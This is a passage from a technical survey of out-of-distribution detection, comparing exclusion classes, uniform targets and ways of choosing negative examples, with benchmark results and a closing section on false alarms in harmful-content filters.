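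If a classifier is trained with uniform targets, no later adjustment to its outputs can recover both the in-distribution probability and the class probabilities. Together these have K independent values, but the classifier's K outputs sum to one, so only K − 1 of them are independent.

### Results for each score

To test the theory, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers using the same network and training schedule for each design. The negatives came from OpenImages, about nine million varied photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. The table shows the share of outside images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of valid ones, averaged over five training runs. The last column also includes classroom scenes and two kinds of noise.

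| Training | Score | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | Highest output | 45.3% | 83.5% | 76.9% | 35.2% |
| Exclusion class | In-distribution probability | 11.9% | 93.9% | 80.9% | 31.1% |
| Exclusion class | Highest known-class output | 40.1% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 35.5% |
| Exclusion class | Converted to uniform-target confidence | 40.3% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 35.6% |

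The choice of score affected the results more than the choice between a uniform target and an exclusion class. With the same kind of score, the two designs differed by less than half a percentage point on average. Changing only the score on the exclusion-class networks changed the result for house numbers by 28 points.

The in-distribution probability was much better for house numbers but worse for CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the tiny-images collection, so the exclusion class may have learned to recognise a difference in style between OpenImages and CIFAR. In separate runs with tiny images as the negatives, the gap between the two exclusion-class scores on CIFAR-10 was about two points instead of ten.

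Which score does best on average also depends on the measure. The in-distribution probability had the lowest average acceptance rate but also the lowest average AUROC, at 88.5%, compared with 90.2% for the other scores. Near inputs remained hard for every system. Each accepted slightly more CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary classifier without negatives, which accepted 80.6% in a single run.

These results weaken the claim that either design is generally better. Earlier comparisons often used a different score for each design. Thulasidasan and colleagues, for example, scored their exclusion class by its own output but took Outlier Exposure results based on the maximum softmax probability. Some of the advantage they found may therefore have come from the difference in scores.

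The ideal outputs are calculated for a network that can learn anything, so they do not settle Dhamija and colleagues' one-region objection. The designs' results matched closely on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the restriction did little harm there, but it could matter for smaller networks or other data.

### Warden's questions about an "unknown" class

In 2018, a plant-disease app's classifier identified a computer keyboard as a damaged crop. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden suggested adding an "unknown" class but warned that developers would then have to decide which objects to include, how many of each to collect, how to handle unknown objects that resemble known ones, and what share of the training data the class should have.

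Warden says an early ImageNet network used to confuse toilet seats and plates. Suppose a classifier has a class for toilet seats but not for plates, and its training data include ten toilet seats and 30 plates that look so similar that it cannot tell them apart. The probability that such an image is in-distribution is 10/40, or 0.25, so an ideal classifier with an exclusion class rejects them all, including the toilet seats. With only three plates, the probability is 10/13, or 0.77, and it accepts them all, including the plates. The number of look-alike plates in the training data therefore determines which mistake the classifier makes.

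Warden also points out that a classifier's outputs reflect how common each class was in training, which may differ from how common it is in use. If a classifier trained to recognize penguins is used in the Amazon jungle, every "penguin" label it produces will presumably be wrong. The usual remedy is to estimate how common each class is where the classifier will be used and adjust the outputs to match.

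For an exclusion class, the adjustment uses odds, meaning the probability of an outsider divided by the probability of a valid input:

new odds = old odds × (outsiders per valid input in use) / (negatives per valid input in training).

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of negatives and valid inputs gives an exclusion probability of 0.70. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If only 5% of real inputs are outsiders, there is one for every 19 valid inputs, so the odds fall to 2.33/19, or 0.12. The exclusion probability is then 0.12/1.12, or about 0.11, so the corrected system accepts an input that the network would have rejected.

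The correction can also raise the exclusion probability. CLINC150's original experiment with 100 out-of-scope training queries had one for every 150 in-scope queries. The test set had one for every 4.5, so the correction should multiply the odds of exclusion by 33. An exclusion probability of 0.10 would become 0.79. This mismatch probably contributed to the low recall of the 151st (out-of-scope) class.

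The correction assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate and that the training negatives contain the same mixture of outsiders as real use. It cannot help a classifier reject teapots if its training negatives included keyboards but no teapots. The correction does not change how inputs rank by in-distribution probability, so the AUROC of that score stays the same. It changes only which inputs fall on each side of a fixed threshold.

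In practice, the weight of the negatives, λ, also affects what the network learns. When Bitterwolf and colleagues cut λ from 1 to 0.1 on CIFAR-100, the average share of outside images accepted rose from 35.0% to 52.4% with a uniform target, and from 33.4% to 41.2% with an exclusion class and the same kind of score. On CIFAR-10, changing λ made little difference.

For the crop app, Warden thought a separate classifier might be enough to check whether an image shows leaves before the disease classifier runs. Such a check estimates the in-distribution probability with a separate network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a detector and classifier worked better together when they shared a network. On CIFAR-100, using the same combined score, the shared version accepted 33.1% of outside images, compared with 41.9% for the separate version. But telling leaves from keyboards is a much easier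 task, so a separate check could still work well for the crop app.

### Where neither source has examples

The in-distribution probability compares how common an input is in the valid data with how common it is among the negatives. If an input never occurs in either, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and under both designs every output for that input gives the same training loss. The network's output then depends on how it extends the patterns it learned from other inputs.

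Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with house numbers as the only negatives. The exclusion class detected new house numbers perfectly, but its output had an AUROC of 24.5% for random noise, meaning that it was usually lower for noise than for real CIFAR-100 photographs. Using the highest known-class output as the score instead raised the AUROC to 67.3% for noise, and from 66.6% to 77.4% on average over six unseen collections. Partly because of these results, they recommend using the highest known-class output in classifiers with an exclusion class when nothing is known about future outsiders.

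Using random noise as the negatives leaves gaps in the training data. Noise can in principle produce every possible image, but the chance of drawing anything like a photograph is so small that none appears in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from random noise. It did so perfectly, but its average AUROC on other inputs from outside CIFAR-10 was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

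### Why confidence grows with distance

In many networks, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

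Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

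Suppose the logits for cat and dog in that region are 0.3x and 0.1x. At x = 10, the gap between them is 2 and the probability of cat is 0.88. At x = 50, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The theorem applies to almost every direction, provided that no region has two classes whose linear functions are identical apart from a constant. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, because nothing in ordinary training pushes two classes toward such a match.

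The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, as some sensor readings can. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. A similar problem could still arise from a software error, such as feeding pixel values from 0 to 255 into a network that expects values from 0 to 1.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks towards uniform outputs on noise images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this lowered average confidence on new noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the minimum for ten classes. But when they searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, the average rose to 98.5%. Training on the highest-confidence version found near each noise image, a method called Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), reduced this figure to 11.2%. Neither method made much difference to confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which stayed at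 about 76%.

Next, they multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until each network reached 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
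| Overconfident after clipping, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Overconfident after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

ACET usually made it harder to push the networks into high confidence, but did not make it impossible for any of them. Among valid images, ACET removed most of the overconfidence for three of the four datasets. Training towards uniform outputs can therefore work well within a limited range of inputs and still fail outside it.

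### Equal slopes or one steep slope

Vernekar and colleagues used the theorem to explain why a uniform target does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. The network stays uncertain at any distance only if its fastest-growing logits grow at exactly the same rate in every outer region. If two logits grow as 0.300x and 0.299x, the gap between them is only 0.01 at x = 10, but at x = 10,000 it is 10, and the confidence is 0.99995. Because the gap is so small near the data, training on negatives there does almost nothing to remove the difference in growth rate.

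For an exclusion class to work far from the training data, its logit only has to grow faster than the others in each outer region; the logits don't have to tie. The network then classifies the input as an outsider with very high confidence. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. It depends on how well the negatives surround the known classes.

One experiment compared a uniform target for negatives with an exclusion class, using two clusters of points in a plane, centred at −10 and 10 on the horizontal axis. When the negatives lay close around the clusters, the network with a uniform target was highly confident about many points further out, while the one with an exclusion class rejected them. When the negatives came from the whole test area, both designs worked. Lee and colleagues had earlier obtained low confidence far from their clusters with a uniform target,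 but their negatives covered a wider area around the clusters.

Kristiadi and colleagues illustrate the same failure with another two-dimensional example, in which Outlier Exposure gave reasonable confidence near the data but too much confidence far from it. They reduced this overconfidence with a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. Their predictions can differ for a distant input, which lowers the average confidence.

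### An exclusion logit that must win

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, which they first released in 2023, built the faster growth into the exclusion class. In their method, PreLoad, the exclusion logit is a weighted sum of the squared features in vector F, with all the weights positive:

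z(K+1) = w(1) × F(1)² + w(2) × F(2)² + … + b.

Suppose a network has a single feature F, a cat logit of 3F, and an exclusion logit of 0.1F². At F = 10, the cat logit is 30 and the exclusion logit is 10. At F = 100, the cat logit is 300 and the exclusion logit is 1,000. The exclusion logit eventually becomes larger as long as the feature keeps growing. Rashid and colleagues prove that this happens for ReLU networks in almost every direction. For other networks, they prove only that no known class's probability approaches 1, which still allows a probability of 0.999.

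The same distinction matters for networks with layer normalisation, which limits the range of values inside the network. Rashid and colleagues note that these networks cannot become arbitrarily confident far from the data. But limited logits can still give high confidence, since a gap of 10 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.99995.

PreLoad's training used 300,000 varied images as negatives, with the usual classification loss. The far-away tests used random noise, either multiplied by 10,000 or moved 10,000 units in a random direction. The benchmark rows average results over six ordinary test sets, including photographs and noise. Each figure is the share of outside inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs.

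| Known classes | Outside inputs | Outlier Exposure | Ordinary exclusion class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Multiplied noise | 100.0% | 53.5% | 0.0% |
| Clothing | Moved noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Clothing | Benchmarks | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multiplied noise | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Moved noise | 100.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Benchmarks | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
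| CIFAR-100 | Multiplied noise | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Moved noise | 100.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Benchmarks | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

Each network with an ordinary exclusion class seems to have accepted either all of the distant noise or none of it. The 20.0% result on CIFAR has an error bar of 20.0 points over five runs, as expected if one network accepted everything and the other four accepted nothing. This fits Vernekar and colleagues' explanation, in which the result depends on whether the exclusion logit happens to grow fastest.

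Energy fine-tuning accepted all the distant noise on both CIFAR datasets. It treats large logits as a sign of a valid input, so the logit growth that makes softmax overconfident also makes the energy score wrong.

Despite its guarantee, PreLoad performed only about as well as an ordinary exclusion class on the benchmarks. Both did much better than Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, though they used the exclusion output as the score while Outlier Exposure used the maximum softmax probability. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, that change of score accounted for only about four points, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

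## 2018–2026: which negative examples to use

A classifier trained on negatives can still give unpredictable answers for inputs that resemble neither the negatives nor its known classes. To reduce this problem, developers can generate negatives from valid inputs, select them from a large collection, or take them from the unlabelled inputs that a deployed system receives.

Collecting more outliers of the same kind helps only up to a point. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived an upper limit on the average loss of a trained detector in use. In simplified form, the limit is

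lowest average loss on the training sources + α × L × D + sampling error.

D is the smallest average distance that the training outliers would have to move to turn into the outsiders the classifier meets in use. L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance, and α is the weight of the outliers. Using 100 times as many training outliers cuts their part of the sampling error by a factor of ten but doesn't change D. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, distant outliers can still work, as they did when Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs to teach a house-number classifier to reject icons.

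Wang and colleagues' method, DAL, shifts the features of each training outlier in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on the result. If real outside images are at a distance of 5 from the training outliers and the shifts cover 2, a gap of at least 3 remains. They report that DAL accepted 2.0 to 13.5 percentage points fewer outside images than Outlier Exposure on the CIFAR datasets.

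### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, generated negatives by altering a valid image until it no longer looked like any known class. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a generator turns codes back into images. Starting from the code of a training image, the method searches for a new code that minimises

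(distance from the original code)² + log[1 + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))],

where the logits z are the classifier's response to the newly generated image.

The first term keeps the new image similar to the original, and the second lowers every logit. The second term is 4.08 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and 0.003 for logits of −6, −9 and −10. A handwritten 3 might lose part of a stroke and no longer resemble any digit. Neal and colleagues then trained an exclusion class on the new images.

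The search is weak because it depends on the classifier it is supposed to correct. A person may still read an image as a 3 even if the classifier gives it a low logit for that digit. If the search finds a small change that only confuses the network, the exclusion class will contain a mislabelled 3.

### Outliers without images

Other methods generate feature vectors instead of images. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) models the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian distribution, which is densest at the class average. It then draws 10,000 random vectors from each distribution and keeps the least likely one as a negative.

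With a single feature, the least likely of 10,000 random vectors would usually lie about four standard deviations from the average. With 1,000 independent features, almost every random vector lies far from the average, and the least likely of 10,000 is only about 8% further out than a typical one. VOS therefore produces negatives just outside each class, as intended.

Negative examples made from a network's own features enter the network at its last layer. They can train that layer to reject unusual combinations of features, but they cannot train earlier layers to detect new ones. If a scene classifier's features encode only colour, for example, these negatives cannot train it to distinguish a white house from snow.

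Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors. The next table gives AUROC for a detector trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, with MS-COCO photographs of other objects as the outside inputs.

| Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, with the energy score | 83.7% |
| Images from Lee and colleagues' type of generator | 83.7% |
| Blends of two valid objects | 61.2–64.0% |
| Valid features with added noise | 66.7–68.0% |
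| Background regions from the training photographs | 63.5–77.3% |
| Feature vectors of pure noise | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs, with Outlier Exposure | 90.2% |

Blends, noisy features and background regions all did worse as negatives than using no negatives. Blends and noisy features can still contain most of a valid object, so training on them teaches the detector to reject valid objects. Du and colleagues similarly think the background regions did worse because they are too close to the valid data. Under the usual overlap rule, some of those regions contain part of a known object.

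Using pure noise as negatives achieved almost half of VOS's gain over the energy score, which suggests that a large part of the benefit comes from having any negatives that are clearly outside the classes. Using real photographs as negatives worked slightly better than VOS.

Du and colleagues also tried putting the VOS negatives in an exclusion class instead of training with their energy-based loss. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, the share of outside objects accepted rose from 47.5% to 65.3% on one dataset and from 44.3% to 53.0% on a dataset of driving scenes. Detection of known objects became slightly less accurate on both datasets.

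### Painting over the object

*Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduces KIRBY, which makes negatives by removing the object from a training photograph and keeping the background. The researchers chose this approach because classifiers often seem to rely on backgrounds. When they showed CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it labelled pictures of the sea as "ship" with a confidence of about 0.6 and pictures of mountains as "airplane" with about 0.4.

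KIRBY computes a class activation map, which scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to the predicted class. It erases the parts that score above a threshold and fills the hole with colours from the surrounding pixels. A photograph of a ship becomes a photograph of water with a smooth patch in the middle. Half of the time, training instead uses a small crop taken far from the patch, so that the network cannot rely on the patch as a sign of a negative.

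Kim and colleagues attach a small rejection network to the original classifier's features and train only that network, so the classifier's answers for accepted inputs stay the same.

The table gives average AUROC as they added each step. STL-10 is a dataset of larger photographs, also in ten classes.

| Negatives | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random region erased | 95.2% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
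| Object erased | 95.3% | 88.8% | 84.3% |
| Object erased and hole filled | 96.3% | 90.1% | 87.8% |
| The same, plus background crops | 97.0% | 92.3% | 89.5% |

Filling the erased region and adding crops mattered more than locating the object. Erasing the object instead of a random region raised AUROC by less than one percentage point, although Kim and colleagues tested this only with unfilled holes. A visible hole gives the network an easy cue, like the section headings that Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove from their Wikipedia text.

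KIRBY assumes that an image without its main object belongs to no known class, which is not always true. In Shah's apple-leaf task, the evidence for "scab" is a set of dark spots. Painting over them with the surrounding green would produce an image of a healthy leaf, which belongs to the known class "healthy". KIRBY's negatives also contain no new objects, so they teach the network that water without a ship is not a ship, but not how to handle an unfamiliar object such as a whale.

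On CIFAR-10, VOS and KIRBY can be roughly compared with real outliers, because the studies used similar networks and the same six outside collections. The figures are the percentages of outside images a system accepts when it accepts 95% of valid ones.

| Negatives | Reported by | Outside images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the energy score | Du and colleagues | 33.0% |
| Images from a generator | Du and colleagues | 37.3% |
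| VOS | Du and colleagues | 24.9% |
| KIRBY | Kim and colleagues | 14.0% |
| Tiny images, Outlier Exposure | Liu and colleagues | 8.5% |
| Tiny images, energy fine-tuning | Liu and colleagues | 3.3% |

The training methods differ, so small gaps in this table mean little, but the gap between generated and real negatives is large. Generated images were also unreliable, since Du and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 83.7% with another type of network. These results give a developer who has suitable real outliers little reason to replace them with generated ones.

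### Selecting from a large pool

Most images in a large collection are so unlike the known classes that the classifier soon learns to reject them easily, after which they contribute little to training. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapted hard-negative mining from object detection to choose more useful images.

ATOM trains a classifier with an exclusion class. Before each epoch, ATOM draws 400,000 random outliers and ranks them from lowest to highest exclusion output, so the images that look most like valid inputs come first. It then skips a fraction q of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images. With q = 1/8, for example, it skips 50,000 images and trains on those ranked from 50,001 to 150,000.

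The hardest outliers are worth skipping because some may belong to the classes the network should accept. The tiny-images collection, the source of both CIFAR datasets, contains near-duplicates of their pictures. A second photograph of a CIFAR cat would rank among the hardest outliers, and without skipping these, ATOM would train the network to reject it.

The table shows how q affects the share of outside images accepted, again at a threshold that accepts 95% of valid ones.

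| Share of the ranking skipped (q) | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 1/8 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 1/4 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 1/2 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 3/4 | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

The hardest outliers worked best for the house-number classifier, whose classes hardly overlap with the collection. For the two CIFAR classifiers, skipping the hardest eighth worked best. Chen and colleagues chose q using separate validation data rather than these results. This led them to 1/2 for CIFAR-100, so their main result there is 32.3% instead of the 26.9% they got with 1/8. A developer who cannot test on the real outsiders also has to choose q without such results.

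Selecting the outliers made a clear difference on CIFAR-100. With the same training method but randomly chosen outliers, the network accepted 51.5% of outside images. On CIFAR-10, the figure with random outliers was already only 2.7%.

ATOM also slightly alters half of the outliers in each batch to make them look as valid as possible to the network. This protects against an attacker who does the same to a test image. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure accepted 3.7% of outside images before such changes and 99.9% after them. ATOM accepted 20.6% of the altered images. When Chen and colleagues kept ATOM's selection of hard outliers but left out the altered training images, the classifier again accepted 99.9%, so hard outliers alone gave no protection against this attack.

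They also analysed a simplified case in which the valid data form one round cloud and most outliers lie far from it. Keeping only the outliers at a middle distance reduces the number of valid examples needed to find the cloud's edge. In one version, the number needed grows as the square root of the number of measurements per input instead of its 0.75th power. With 10,000 measurements, that is 100 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

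ATOM relies on the network's current ranking, which may be wrong, especially early in training. Ming, Fan and Li (2022) addressed this in *POEM*. Their method keeps a range of plausible boundaries between valid inputs and outliers. In each round, it picks one boundary at random, weighted by how well it fits the data so far, and selects the outliers closest to it. The boundaries vary widely between rounds at first, so the method tries many kinds of outlier. They become more alike as evidence accumulates, and the selection concentrates on the hardest cases.

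### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Much of the early work on training with outliers relied on 80 Million Tiny Images. After other researchers found slurs among its labels and offensive images in the collection, its creators withdrew it in 2020 and asked people to delete their copies. Later researchers used replacements such as Tamang and colleagues' cleaned subset and Wan and colleagues' classes from Tiny ImageNet.

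The choice of replacement can change results as much as the choice of method. When Chen and colleagues trained ATOM with ImageNet-RC, a variant of ImageNet, instead of the tiny images, the share of outside images accepted by their CIFAR-100 classifier fell from 32.3% to 15.5%. Switching from Outlier Exposure to ATOM on the tiny images produced a similar drop, from 49.2% to 32.3%. With ImageNet-RC, ATOM also worked best using the hardest outliers without skipping any, because ImageNet-RC contains far fewer near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures than the tiny images do.

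A new method that uses ImageNet-RC may therefore look better than an older one only because its outliers are better. Researchers can no longer properly obtain the original collection, so to compare the methods fairly, they have to retrain the older one with the new outliers.

### Unlabelled inputs from use

A deployed classifier receives exactly the kinds of outsider its developers want it to reject, but they are unlabelled and mixed in with mostly valid inputs. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) developed WOODS for this situation in *Training OOD Detectors in Their Natural Habitats*.

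Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs labelled valid and 1,000 unlabelled photographs collected during use, of which 900 are valid and 100 are outsiders. The simplest approach is to label all the unlabelled photographs as negatives. The training set would then contain 1,000 valid photographs labelled valid and 900 labelled negative, so the ideal exclusion output for a typical valid photograph would be 900/1,900, or about 0.47. The ideal output for an outsider would be 1, because outsiders appear only among the negatives.

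An ideal network could still rank the outsiders above the valid photographs, but a real network given 900 misleading labels and only 100 useful ones might memorise individual valid photographs to fit both sets of labels. A uniform target would also train it to make low-confidence predictions on its own classes.

WOODS turns the task into a constrained problem. It trains the network to accept as few unlabelled inputs as possible, subject to two limits:

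- it rejects at most a set share of the labelled valid inputs, such as 5%
- its classification error on the known classes stays below a set level.

In the example, the best possible detector rejects all 100 outsiders and 5% of the 900 valid photographs, for a total of 145 photographs. Rejecting more would mean rejecting a larger share of the valid photographs, which would break the first limit if the labelled photographs look like the valid unlabelled ones. The method therefore does not require knowing which unlabelled photographs are valid, or how many. In practice, it replaces the counts with smooth functions and raises the penalty for breaking a limit as training proceeds, which adds settings to tune.

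The first limit protects only valid inputs that resemble the labelled ones. If users have a new camera that gives photographs a blue tint, the network can reject every tinted photograph without breaking the limit. WOODS would then learn to reject valid inputs from its own users, and the error measured on the old labelled photographs would not reveal the problem.

### How close negatives should be

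Several of these methods assume that negatives close to the known classes are the most useful. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-100 by training with three sets of outliers: house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images.

Mukhoti and colleagues designed the generated images to look similar to CIFAR-100 pictures without showing any of its classes. One part of the generator's loss rewarded visual similarity, as measured by another network's features. Another rewarded disagreement among six classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, on the theory that they would disagree about an image from an unknown class. The researchers kept only images with a moderate level of disagreement. The resulting images look like jumbled pieces of real objects.

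The table gives AUROC for two types of network after Outlier Exposure with each set.

| Outliers in training | ResNet-50: house numbers | ResNet-50: Tiny ImageNet | Wide ResNet: house numbers | Wide ResNet: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 79.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | – | 80.0% | – | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| Generated images | 87.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 85.6% |

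The order fits the assumption. The generated images helped most, even with house numbers, which look nothing like them. They also did better than the earlier generated images in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, perhaps because six classifiers helped select them. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case.

However, the experiment does not separate the effect of closeness from that of variety. CIFAR-10 photographs are both closer to CIFAR-100 and more varied than house numbers, and the generated images may be more varied still. Some of the differences are also small. With the Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 and house numbers were almost equally useful for detecting Tiny ImageNet pictures, and Mukhoti and colleagues do not report how much their results varied across repeated runs.

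Palechor and colleagues' three ImageNet protocols test whether a network trained to reject close negatives also rejects more distant inputs. Bisgin and colleagues later found only small benefits on the harder protocols at a false positive rate of 10%. The next table gives the original correct classification rates for unseen classes at a stricter false positive rate of 1%.

| Known classes | Negative classes | Unseen classes | Plain softmax | Exclusion class | Entropic Open-Set |
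|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals | 32.6% | 34.2% | 40.9% |
| 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 18.9% | 11.1% | 23.3% |
| 151 mixed | 97 mixed | 164 mixed | – | 24.1% | 29.8% |

In the first two rows, the negatives are closer to the known classes than the unseen classes are. Training with unfamiliar hunting dogs as negatives raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points with the Entropic Open-Set loss and lowered it with an exclusion class, although a cat might seem easier to reject than an unfamiliar hunting dog. The network can learn which breeds to reject without learning what all its known breeds have in common. The hunting-dog protocol also has less than half as many negative images as the first protocol, so closeness may not be the only reason for the difference.

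In the last row, plain softmax has no result because too many unseen images had a probability that rounded to 1. Training with negatives at least made a false positive rate of 1% possible.

Negatives can also help without entering the training set. Palechor and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training, checking after each epoch how well the network separated known from negative images. On the 116 dogs, this rule stopped the plain softmax network after 20 of 120 epochs and raised its rate at 1% false positives from 32.6% to 54.3%. The Entropic Open-Set network reached 53.5% with the same rule. Much of the apparent benefit of training with negatives in that protocol may therefore be available by using them only to choose when to stop. On the hunting dogs, however, stopping early lowered the plain softmax rate from 18.9% to 13.4%.

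Wan and colleagues' results on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark also show that similar negatives do not always help. Outlier Exposure barely improved their ImageNet-200 classifier on inputs that resembled its training classes, although the outliers came from other ImageNet classes.

### Outsiders that pass with high confidence

Average results can hide the outsiders that cause the most trouble, which are those classified with high confidence. If a system sends only uncertain cases to a person, these outsiders receive no further check. Chen, Xiao and Fang studied such cases in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (May 2026), including an unfamiliar bird that resembles a nighthawk and an unfamiliar aircraft that resembles a C-47.

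One study trained a simple classifier on features from frozen image encoders, using only the known classes and no negatives. It then measured how many images from unknown classes each detection method accepted as known, both overall and among those to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence. On 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, the maximum softmax probability method accepted 16.3% of all images of unknown species but 44.2% of the high-confidence ones.

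A stronger encoder can make this worse. In a test with 50 known and 50 unknown types of aircraft, replacing ResNet-50 with the newer DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft accepted and labelled correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence outsiders accepted from 48.4% to 86.9%. Better features help the classifier tell known aircraft apart, so it becomes more confident about the nearest match. An unseen variant of a known aircraft shares most of these features, and softmax only compares the known types with each other.

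This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the encoder. The ResNet-50 system accepted and correctly classified so few known aircraft that it was hardly usable, and Chen, Xiao and Fang did not set the two systems to reject the same share of valid images. The result shows that better features did not remove the problem, but it does not measure how much worse they made it.

Their main comparison of methods used only DINOv2 and did match the share of valid images rejected. ViM, one of the methods, measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. EGUR-A, their own method, combines a similar measure with checks on the predicted class. These include whether the image lies close enough to that class's training examples, and whether those are clearly closer than examples of other classes. The check with the worst score determines the result.

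| | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images rejected by every method | 41.1% | 69.8% | 23.8% |
| High-confidence outsiders accepted: maximum softmax probability | 26.1% | 32.6% | 84.7% |
| High-confidence outsiders accepted: energy | 33.3% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| High-confidence outsiders accepted: ViM | 24.6% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| High-confidence outsiders accepted: EGUR-A | 19.8% | 7.1% | 33.6% |

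EGUR-A did best in all three tests, but it rejected many valid images to do so. It rejected about 70% of them on aircraft and almost a quarter on ImageNet, where it still accepted a third of the high-confidence outsiders. Far outsiders were easier to reject, and the bird and aircraft versions of EGUR-A accepted no texture images.

If the encoder gives an unseen aircraft the same features as a known one, no later check on those features can separate the two. Chen, Xiao and Fang suggest training encoders on hard negatives close to the known classes, which could teach the encoders to keep the distinguishing details, but they did not test this.

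## 2020–2026: harmless look-alikes in classifiers for harmful content

A content filter's known classes are kinds of harmful material, such as hate speech or threats. Its "safe" class is an exclusion class because it covers everything else, from recipes and tax questions to a newspaper report that quotes a racist chant. Some filters have a separate output for this class, and others treat an input as safe when every harm output is low.

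A false alarm is harmless material that a filter flags, and a miss is harmful material that it lets through. The hardest inputs are near outsiders, which are harmless but share words or shapes with harmful material.

### Learning words instead of meaning

Suppose a developer trains a hate-speech filter on 1,000 hateful posts, 600 of which contain a slur, and 1,000 harmless posts about cooking and sport. None of the harmless posts contains the slur, so the filter can learn to recognise the 600 posts by that word alone. It will then flag a victim's report that repeats the slur, and a post by someone who has reclaimed it for their own group. An image filter trained on pornography and landscapes can make the same mistake with bare skin and flag a medical photograph of a rash.

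*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's moderation model sometimes labelled the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of which were hateful, so a filter that looked only at the phrase would be right to give it an 81% probability of hate. One of the four harmless examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail, but there were too few such examples to stop the model from associating the phrase with hate.

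*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested this explanation directly by removing words associated with attacks from harmless prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. Filters then refused far fewer of the prompts.

### HateCheck's paired tests

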